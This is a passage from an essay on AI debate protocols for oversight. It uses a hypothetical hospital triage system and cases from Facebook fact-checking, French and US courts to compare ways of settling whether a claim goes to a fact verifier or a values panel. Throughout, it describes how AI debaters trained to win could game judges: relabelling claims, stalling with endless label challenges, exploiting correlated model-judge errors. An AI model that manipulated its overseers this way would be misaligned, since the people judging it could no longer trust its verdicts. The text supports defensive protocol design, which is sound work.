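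Facebook's exemption of opinion from fact-checking made the "opinion" label unusually valuable. If fact-checkers would have rated a post false 90% of the time, the label reduced that risk to zero, however weak the post's argument. A two-judge debate would instead send value claims to the normative judge. If the hospital sent factual claims to a verifier but let the debaters say whatever they liked about values, it would create the same incentive to present factual claims as value claims.

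The dispute became widely known in the summer of 2020, when a group of senators led by Elizabeth Warren wrote to Zuckerberg about it. The exemption lost much of its importance after January 2025, when Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Once the fact-checkers' ratings ended, American users had nothing to be exempt from.

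### Did it help to agree on the questions first?

The four cases differ in who separated facts from values and what that person or organisation stood to gain.

| Case | Who separated facts from values | Was the separation disputed? | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Two psychologists | Not as far as is known | Police and their critics both got some of what they wanted |
| Science court | Scientist-judges, under the plan | Yes, critics doubted it was possible | Nobody, since it had no full trial |
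| Toxic limits | The agency setting the limit | Often not, because few people could see it | The agency, which avoided blame |
| Facebook | Facebook | Yes, by the authors and later by senators | The CO2 Coalition, which could advertise again |

Denver may have succeeded because the policymakers named the three dimensions before the experts rated the bullets on them. At Facebook, the argument about whether the column was opinion began after the scientists had rated it false, so everyone knew which answer would help which side. An agency can also know what limit will result when it chooses its curve and decides how to describe that choice.

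The double counting of harm suggests that not knowing the ratings in advance may have helped the two sides agree on what to rate. If the police had known that the ratings for injury and danger to bystanders would be nearly identical, they could have objected to listing both. Their critics would then have had a reason to insist on both, and the list could have become as contentious as the bullets.

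But the parties in Denver weren't completely ignorant, since they had favourite bullets and had already consulted experts. They also had an advantage unrelated to timing: there was a bullet that both sides could prefer to the old one. If every gain in stopping effectiveness had brought an equal increase in injuries, the parties could still have agreed on the same dimensions in advance, and the experts could have rated the bullets just as accurately, but equal weights would have produced a clear loser. That side might then have attacked the weights, the experts or the list of dimensions. A good test of the timing explanation would be a case in which the parties agreed on the questions early and one of them accepted an answer it disliked, but none of the four cases fits that description.

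Hammond continued to defend the method. *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, which he and two colleagues published in 1992, argues that failing to separate truth from justice wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes, and it gives four examples. Hammond and his colleagues favoured the method and chose the examples themselves, so the examples can show that it sometimes works, but not how often.

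The science court plan also set the questions before the answers, since the case managers would submit their statements before the hearing. But the case managers would be advocates who already knew the research, so they could be expected to choose statements they thought they could win. AI debaters who had read the hospital's records would do the same. The supporter would propose the overall error rate, and the opponent would propose the rate among older patients.

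The hospital could follow Denver's procedure more closely by having the patients' panel choose the measures before anyone calculates the rates. The panel would then have no reason to favor a measure for the side it helps. But it also wouldn't know where the rates differ, so it might not ask about older patients.

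## How can a dispute over a claim's label be settled?

The hospital can prevent some label disputes by having its panel choose the measures before anyone calculates the rates, but the debaters will still make claims that nobody planned for. Suppose the supporter says "the system is safe", meaning that 12 mistakes in 1,000 is acceptable. The supporter wants the verifier to judge this claim, and the opponent wants the panel to judge it. As before, an informed panel would allow only 5 mistakes in 1,000, so the claim is false. The verifier would accept it 70% of the time and the panel 30%.

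There are at least seven ways to settle a dispute over a claim's label, ranging from a default rule that requires almost no extra work to a hearing before both judges. No known experiment has tried any of them on labels in an AI debate. The evidence consists of calculations with invented numbers, the theory of debate, and the experience of courts that have had to settle who decides a case.

### A default for unclear claims

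The simplest remedy is a rule, published before the debate, that sends every unclear claim to the same judge. US law has a default of this kind for arbitration, in which people agree to let a private decision-maker settle a dispute instead of a court. The US Supreme Court's *First Options of Chicago, Inc. v. Kaplan et al* (1995) concerned a firm that sought money from Manuel Kaplan, his wife and his investment company. Only the company had signed the document with an arbitration clause. The Kaplans objected that the arbitrators had no power over them personally, but the arbitrators rejected the objection and ruled for the firm. The Court held that judges should decide for themselves whether the Kaplans had agreed to arbitration. Arbitrators make the final decision on that question only if there is "clear and unmistakable" evidence that the parties agreed to let them.

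The hospital could send every claim to the panel unless the claim is clearly empirical, because the hospital considers it worse for a value claim to bypass the panel than for a factual claim to reach it. To show that a claim is clearly empirical, a debater would have to name a result in the records that would prove it false. For "the system ranks no more than 12 in 1,000 patients too low", that result is a count of 13 or more. For "the system is safe", the supporter could name a result only by first choosing an acceptable rate, and choosing that rate is the panel's job. The claim would therefore go to the panel, where it has a 30% chance of acceptance.

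The default takes almost no resources to run, but its mistakes all send claims to the panel. The opponent could exploit this by making the labels of true factual claims look unclear. For example, the verifier would accept the claim about the error rate 90% of the time, but a panel that distrusts the company would accept it only 50% of the time. If the opponent can make the claim's label look unclear in 40% of debates, its chance of acceptance falls from 90% to 74%.

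### A reviewer who rules only on labels

A default doesn't help when the debaters disagree about whether a claim is clear. The hospital could appoint a reviewer to rule only on labels. France's Tribunal des conflits has a similar role. It mainly decides whether the administrative or judicial courts should hear a case when this is uncertain. The administrative courts generally hear disputes with public bodies, and the judicial courts hear most other cases.

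Each of the two high courts elects four of the tribunal's eight judges. Until 2015 the minister of justice broke ties. According to Revue générale du droit's *Chapitre deux* (2021), the minister did this only 11 times in more than 3,000 decisions, but critics objected to a politician helping to decide which court heard a case. One of the tribunal's judges resigned in 1997 after the minister broke a tie.

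A working group on reforming the tribunal (Groupe de travail Réforme du Tribunal des conflits, 2013) considered several other ways to break ties. It worried that an outsider with a ninth vote would in effect decide the case alone, without clear authority. Drawing lots to get an odd number of judges would make the result look like chance, and giving the president a casting vote would end the equality between the two courts. The group proposed that the eight judges deliberate again and, if they were still tied, hold a new hearing with two more judges from each court. France adopted this plan in 2015. Twelve judges can also tie, but the group expected that fresh arguments and the duty to reach a decision would prevent this. A hospital could form its own group of reviewers in the same way, with equal numbers from the panel and from the people who check its records.

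The 57 cases the tribunal decided in 2012 took an average of about seven and a half months. An AI reviewer could rule on a label in seconds, but a human reviewer would delay the debate every time a label was disputed.

Many of the French cases arose because neither court thought it had jurisdiction. Lower administrative courts referred 27 of the 57 after a judicial court had declined them. The tribunal sent 19 of those back to the judicial courts and divided two between the systems. The hospital could have the same problem if the verifier finds nothing about "safe" in the records and the panel considers safety a technical matter. The reviewer therefore needs the power to require either the verifier or the panel to rule.

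It also matters who can ask for a ruling. In France a prefect, who represents the state locally, can ask the tribunal to take a case away from the judicial courts. Ministers once had a matching power over cases before the Conseil d'État, but Revue générale du droit reports that they never used it, and the 2015 law dropped it. The tribunal agreed with the prefect in four of the five such cases it decided in 2012, so prefects don't seem to have abused their power. AI debaters trained to win might be less restrained. The hospital should give both debaters the same right to challenge a label.

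Even a specialised court can struggle to get other courts to follow its rulings. In 1955 the tribunal considered an accident at a holiday camp run by a ministry, and decided that the judicial courts should hear the claim because the camp operated like a private one. In later cases about similar services, the Conseil d'État avoided the ruling by finding that each service differed from a private one. The tribunal abandoned its position in 1983. A hospital panel that disliked a ruling about the word "safe" could likewise treat the next safety claim as different. The reviewer should therefore label each disputed claim individually rather than issue general rules for the judges to apply.

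Finally, a debater could waste time by challenging every label. US arbitration law has a similar weakness. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Schein Inc v Archer White Sales Inc* (2019) describes a Supreme Court ruling on contracts that let the arbitrator decide whether a dispute belongs in arbitration. A court has to respect such a contract even if it thinks the argument for arbitration is "wholly groundless". Someone can therefore delay a case by having the arbitrator consider a hopeless argument.

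A small penalty for failed challenges could discourage this. Suppose the reviewer is right 90% of the time and the wrong label would raise a debater's chance of winning the premise by 40 percentage points. Challenging a correct label gains the debater 4 points on average. If the penalty is equivalent to 5 points, the debater also loses 4.5 points on average, so the challenge isn't worth making. Challenging a wrong label still gains 36 points on average and loses only half a point. The penalty becomes less useful as the reviewer's accuracy approaches 50%, because good and bad challenges then succeed about equally often.

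### Debating the label

A reviewer who rules alone may miss something the debaters know, so the hospital could treat the label as another subclaim and let them argue about it. The supporter might say that "safe" means "makes fewer mistakes than the nurses", which the verifier can check against the records. The opponent might reply that the panel never approved this meaning, so the verifier would in effect be deciding what risk is acceptable. This reply applies the test of effect that US courts use in sentencing.

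The two-judge protocol sends every subclaim to a judge according to its label, so the subclaim "'the system is safe' is an empirical claim" needs a label of its own. If the debaters dispute that label too, they create another subclaim, and so on without end. A debater who expects to lose on safety could keep disputing labels so that the debate never reaches the question of whether the system is safe.

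Courts have had to stop a similar regress in arbitration law. In *Coinbase v. Suski* (2024), users of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, sued over a promotional sweepstake, and Coinbase asked for arbitration. The users had agreed to a contract that sent all disputes to an arbitrator, including disputes about whether the arbitrator had the power to decide. But they had also entered the sweepstake, whose rules gave California courts sole authority over disputes about the promotion. The US Supreme Court distinguished four levels of dispute, and each has a counterpart at the hospital.

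| Level | In the Coinbase case | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| First | Did the sweepstake break the law? | Is the system safe? |
| Second | Did the parties agree to arbitrate that question? | Which judge should rule on safety? |
| Third | Who decides whether they agreed? | Who decides which judge should rule? |
| Fourth | Which contract applies, if the two give different answers at the third level? | Which rule applies, if two rules name different reviewers? |

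According to SCOTUSblog, the first three levels came from earlier cases and the fourth was new. All the justices agreed that a court must decide which contract applies. They reasoned that arbitration depends on an agreement, so somebody has to establish what the parties agreed to before an arbitrator has any power. A court can do this because its authority doesn't come from either contract.

The hospital's board could play the same role. It appointed both judges, so its authority doesn't depend on how anyone labels a claim, and nobody would have to label the dispute itself as factual or value-based. The debaters would argue about a label once, within a word limit, and the reviewer's ruling would be final. If two of the hospital's rules named different reviewers, the board would choose between them.

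Coinbase warned that the ruling would cause chaos by making it easier to challenge contracts that give this power to arbitrators, but the US Supreme Court disagreed. AI debaters would have more opportunities to make such challenges than people in a lawsuit, and arguing takes them little effort, so the hospital shouldn't rely on them to hold back. Even with a word limit, a debater could use the argument about the label to repeat its case on safety, and a more persuasive debater might win both arguments.

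### Splitting the claim

The hospital may not need to label "the system is safe" as a factual or value claim if it splits the claim into an error rate, which the verifier reports, and an acceptable limit, which the panel sets.

The panel should set its limit before it learns the rate. Otherwise, a member who opposes the system could choose 11, just below the rate, to block it, and a supporter could choose 13, just above the rate, to let it pass. The hospital could then use the median of the members' limits, which is hard to manipulate. With 25 members, the median is the 13th limit in numerical order. If the median is 8, a member whose honest answer is 5 can't lower it by answering 0, though doing so would lower an average by 0.2.

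The supporter can still try to persuade the panel to set a limit of 12 or more, but can no longer get the verifier to decide the limit. If the records leave the rate uncertain, the empirical judge can report a probability, as Jeffrey suggested, and the panel can say how certain it needs to be.

Splitting a claim requires an extra ruling and can move the dispute to the choice of measure. "Ranked too low" might become "waited at least 20 minutes longer than a specialist would have advised", and the debaters might then dispute whether 20 minutes is the right figure. The opponent could also ask for further splits, and every extra ruling could be wrong. If all four required premises are true and each ruling is right 90% of the time, splitting two of the premises lowers the chance that the hospital accepts all four from 66% to 53%. The hospital could therefore allow one split per claim unless both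 debaters want more.

Some claims, such as "the system treats patients with respect", don't split usefully into factual and value parts, and the debaters may still disagree about which judge should decide them.

### Asking both judges first

Before anyone argues about such a claim's label, the hospital could put the claim to both judges separately. If both accept it or both reject it, the label can't affect the verdict, so nobody needs to settle the dispute over the label.

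The same procedure would work for "the system is safe" if the hospital hadn't split the claim. If the judges' verdicts are independent, both accept the claim 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3) and both reject it 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). They disagree the other 58% of the time, so a reviewer rules on 58 of every 100 such disputes instead of all 100.

This saves work without changing the results. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the claim's chance of acceptance is

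0.21 + 0.49 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.34

Here 0.49 is the chance that only the verifier accepts the claim, and 0.09 is the chance that only the panel does. The result is the same 34% as when the reviewer rules on every label.

This method requires a second verdict on each disputed claim. If both judges cost the same to consult, asking both first is cheaper when a ruling on a label costs more than about 2.4 times as much as a verdict. In practice, checking the records costs much less than convening a panel, so the method makes most sense for claims that would probably have gone to the panel anyway.

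When two French courts have given contradictory decisions, a party has two months to go to the Tribunal des conflits, according to Service Public's *What is the Dispute Tribunal used for?* (2025). The tribunal decided one such case in 2011 and none in 2012, probably because its other procedures settle most disputes before both courts have ruled.

The hospital should keep the verdicts from the reviewer, who could otherwise choose whichever label led to the decision they preferred. The Supreme Court made the related point in *First Options* that how closely a higher court reviews a decision should depend on what each court is better placed to do, not on which result a standard is likely to produce.

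### Requiring both judges to accept

The hospital could also require both judges to accept a disputed claim, so the claim wouldn't need a label. The false claim that the system is safe would then pass only 21% of the time.

But more true claims would fail if both the verifier and the panel had to accept them. Suppose a better system ranks only 4 in 1,000 patients too low, which is within the limit of 5 that an informed panel would set. The verifier would accept "the system is safe" 90% of the time and the panel 80% of the time. If their verdicts are independent, both would accept it only 72% of the time. The table compares this rule with the alternatives under the same assumption.

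| Rule | False claim passes | True claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| Panel decides | 30% | 80% |
| Reviewer chooses the judge and is right 90% of the time | 34% | 81% |
| Both judges rule, and the same reviewer chooses if they differ | 34% | 81% |
| Both judges must accept | 21% | 72% |
| One acceptance is enough | 79% | 98% |

Letting the panel decide works well here because the claim really is about values, but it would work less well on a factual claim that the panel distrusted. Requiring both judges to accept a claim stops 13 more of every 100 false claims than using a reviewer does, but it also stops 9 more of every 100 true ones. If three quarters of disputed claims are true, the stricter rule is worthwhile only when accepting a false claim is at least twice as bad as rejecting a true one.

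If disputing a claim's label were enough to require both judges, the opponent could exploit the rule. With a panel that distrusts the company, the opponent could dispute the label of the true claim about the error rate and cut its chance of acceptance from 90% to 45% without offering any evidence. The hospital should therefore decide before the debate which claims need both judges.

### When both judges make the same mistake

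Two judges who answer different questions can still make mistakes together, because they hear the same debaters and rely on the same records. Suppose that in half of all debates the records make a system look safer than it is. In those debates, the verifier accepts the false claim 95% of the time and the panel accepts it 55% of the time. In the other half, the rates are 45% and 5%. The averages are still 70% and 30%, but both judges now accept the claim in the same debate about 27% of the time, instead of the 21% expected if their mistakes were independent.

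In general, if the judges accept a claim with probabilities *p* and *q*, and the correlation between their verdicts is φ, then

chance that both accept = *pq* + φ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The probability that both judges accept the false claim is 0.21 + 0.21φ, where φ is the correlation between their verdicts. If both judges were language models, the correlation might be high. At 0.39, the average that Kohli measured among nine models, both would accept the false claim 29% of the time. The panel alone accepts it 30% of the time, so requiring a second acceptance would provide almost no protection. The true claim would pass 77% of the time instead of 72%, because the judges would agree more often.

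Correlation also weakens the method of asking both judges first, but it does so by making their disagreements reveal fewer mistakes. The false claim's chance of acceptance stays at 34%. Out of 100 such claims, the panel wrongly accepts 30. If the verdicts are independent, the verifier rejects 9 of those 30, which would give the hospital a reason to look at them again. At a correlation of 0.39, the verifier rejects fewer than one of the 30.

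Using different kinds of AI model as judges can help. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and smaller ones that anyone can download. If two judges each wrongly accept a claim 30% of the time, both accept it 21% of the time at the higher correlation and 10% at the lower one. However, the smaller models were right only 66% of the time on the same test, compared with 92% for the three leading ones, so requiring a smaller model to agree would also block many true claims.

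### A joint hearing

If a reviewer concludes that a claim is mixed, so that neither label is right, the two judges could hear it together. For "the system treats patients with respect", a statistician would explain what the records show about waiting times and complaints, and how reliable those records are. Panel members could ask for other figures, such as complaints from people who don't speak the local language. A mechanical verifier can't take part in such a discussion, so the hospital would need a person or a model that can.

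The French tribunal has a similar last resort. According to Service Public, the tribunal may rehear a case itself when the two court systems have contradicted each other, and nobody can appeal against its decisions.

If both judges vote on the whole claim, ties could be common. Suppose each of four statisticians has a 70% chance of accepting a claim, and each of four patients has a 30% chance. If they vote independently, they tie about 30% of the time. The claim then has a 35% chance of acceptance if a tie counts as a rejection, and a 65% chance if it counts as an acceptance. The French judges tie far less often, perhaps because they share legal training and all answer the same question. The hospital could avoid most of the problem by letting everyone join the discussion but letting only the panel vote on what is acceptable.

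A joint hearing takes everyone's time and loses some of the benefits of separate judges, since the statisticians learn what depends on their figures and the patients may defer to the statisticians on questions of value. The supporter could exploit that deference if its best evidence is numerical. The evidence that discussion would improve the verdict is weak, since discussion didn't make people's majority votes more accurate in the October 2026 study of debate.

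### Does the decision depend on the claim?

The hospital can ignore a label dispute if the decision would be the same either way. Li and colleagues propose a debate protocol that includes a way to measure how much an answer depends on its subclaims. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can pick a subclaim to debate further, or object that the answer is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims. If his objection is correct, Alice loses.

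The measure is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights must add up to at least 1 for every set of subclaims that would change the answer if Alice were wrong about all of them. The smallest total weight that satisfies this condition is ρ. Bob picks a subclaim at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's main answer is wrong, the subclaims she is wrong about have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them.

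Suppose the hospital has agreed to adopt the system if it beats the nurses on at least 6 of 10 measures, and the supporter claims it does so on 8. The opponent has to overturn 3 of those 8 results to change the decision, so each of the 8 gets a weight of 1/3, and ρ is about 2.7. A wrong label on one measure can change the decision only if at least two other results are also wrong, so the label probably isn't worth a long dispute.

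The answer is different when the hospital's decision requires four premises to all hold. Overturning any one changes the decision, so each premise has a weight of 1 and ρ is 4. With *n* required premises, ρ is *n*. If safety is one of them, its label matters. The hospital couldn't sensibly avoid this by treating safety as one of ten advantages, because being fast and cheap doesn't make up for being unsafe.

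The number of questions to human judges grows quickly when debaters break premises down several times. With *d* levels, one run of the protocol catches a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. Li and colleagues prove that for any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, a single run may have only a 1 in 64 chance of catching the mistake, and the hospital would need about 190 runs to have a 95% chance.

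The protocol has one human judge and no labels, but similar arithmetic suggests when to settle a label. If each of the four premises at every level also required a subclaim that its label is correct, ρ would double to 8, and the number of questions would rise from the order of 4³ = 64 to 8³ = 512. Disputing labels only for claims that reach a judge would just double the number, to about 128, as would asking both judges about those claims. The hospital should therefore leave a claim unlabelled while the debaters are still breaking it down.

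The protocol could also limit how many labels a debater may challenge. In the debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, the verifier checks only the step that the opposing debater picks out. An opponent could similarly choose the one label it most wants the reviewer to check. This would work well if the opponent can tell which label matters most, but if several labels were wrong, the others would remain uncorrected.

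### A proposed order

The following procedure is a proposal that puts the remedies in order from cheapest to most expensive. Nobody has tested it.

1. Ignore the dispute if the decision would be the same whether the claim passed or failed.
2. Apply the published default. The verifier hears the claim if a debater can name a result in the records that would prove it false. Otherwise, the panel hears it. Either debater can object, at the risk of a small penalty.
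3. If a debater objects, split the claim once, if possible. The panel chooses the measure and the limit before it learns the result.
4. Put a claim that won't split to both judges separately, and don't tell them that its label is in dispute. If they agree, their verdict stands.
5. If they differ, let the debaters argue about the label once, within a word limit, before a reviewer who doesn't know the verdicts. The reviewer chooses a judge or declares the claim mixed, and the ruling is final.
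6. Hold a joint hearing on a mixed claim, and let only the panel vote on what is acceptable.

The hospital would require both judges' acceptance only for claims that the panel had listed before the debate. The list should be short and contain claims that could lead to deaths if wrongly accepted.

The claim "The system is safe" would probably go no further than the third step. The decision depends on it, and the supporter can't name a result that would disprove it without first choosing a limit, so it goes to the panel by default. If the supporter objects, the panel names a limit of 5, the verifier reports 12, and the claim fails. The claim "The system treats patients with respect" could go as far as a joint hearing.

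The debaters would also have the most to gain at the third step, because each will press the panel to choose the measure that suits its side. The panel could ask for both the overall error rate and the rate among older patients and set a limit for each, as long as one of the debaters has told it that age might matter.
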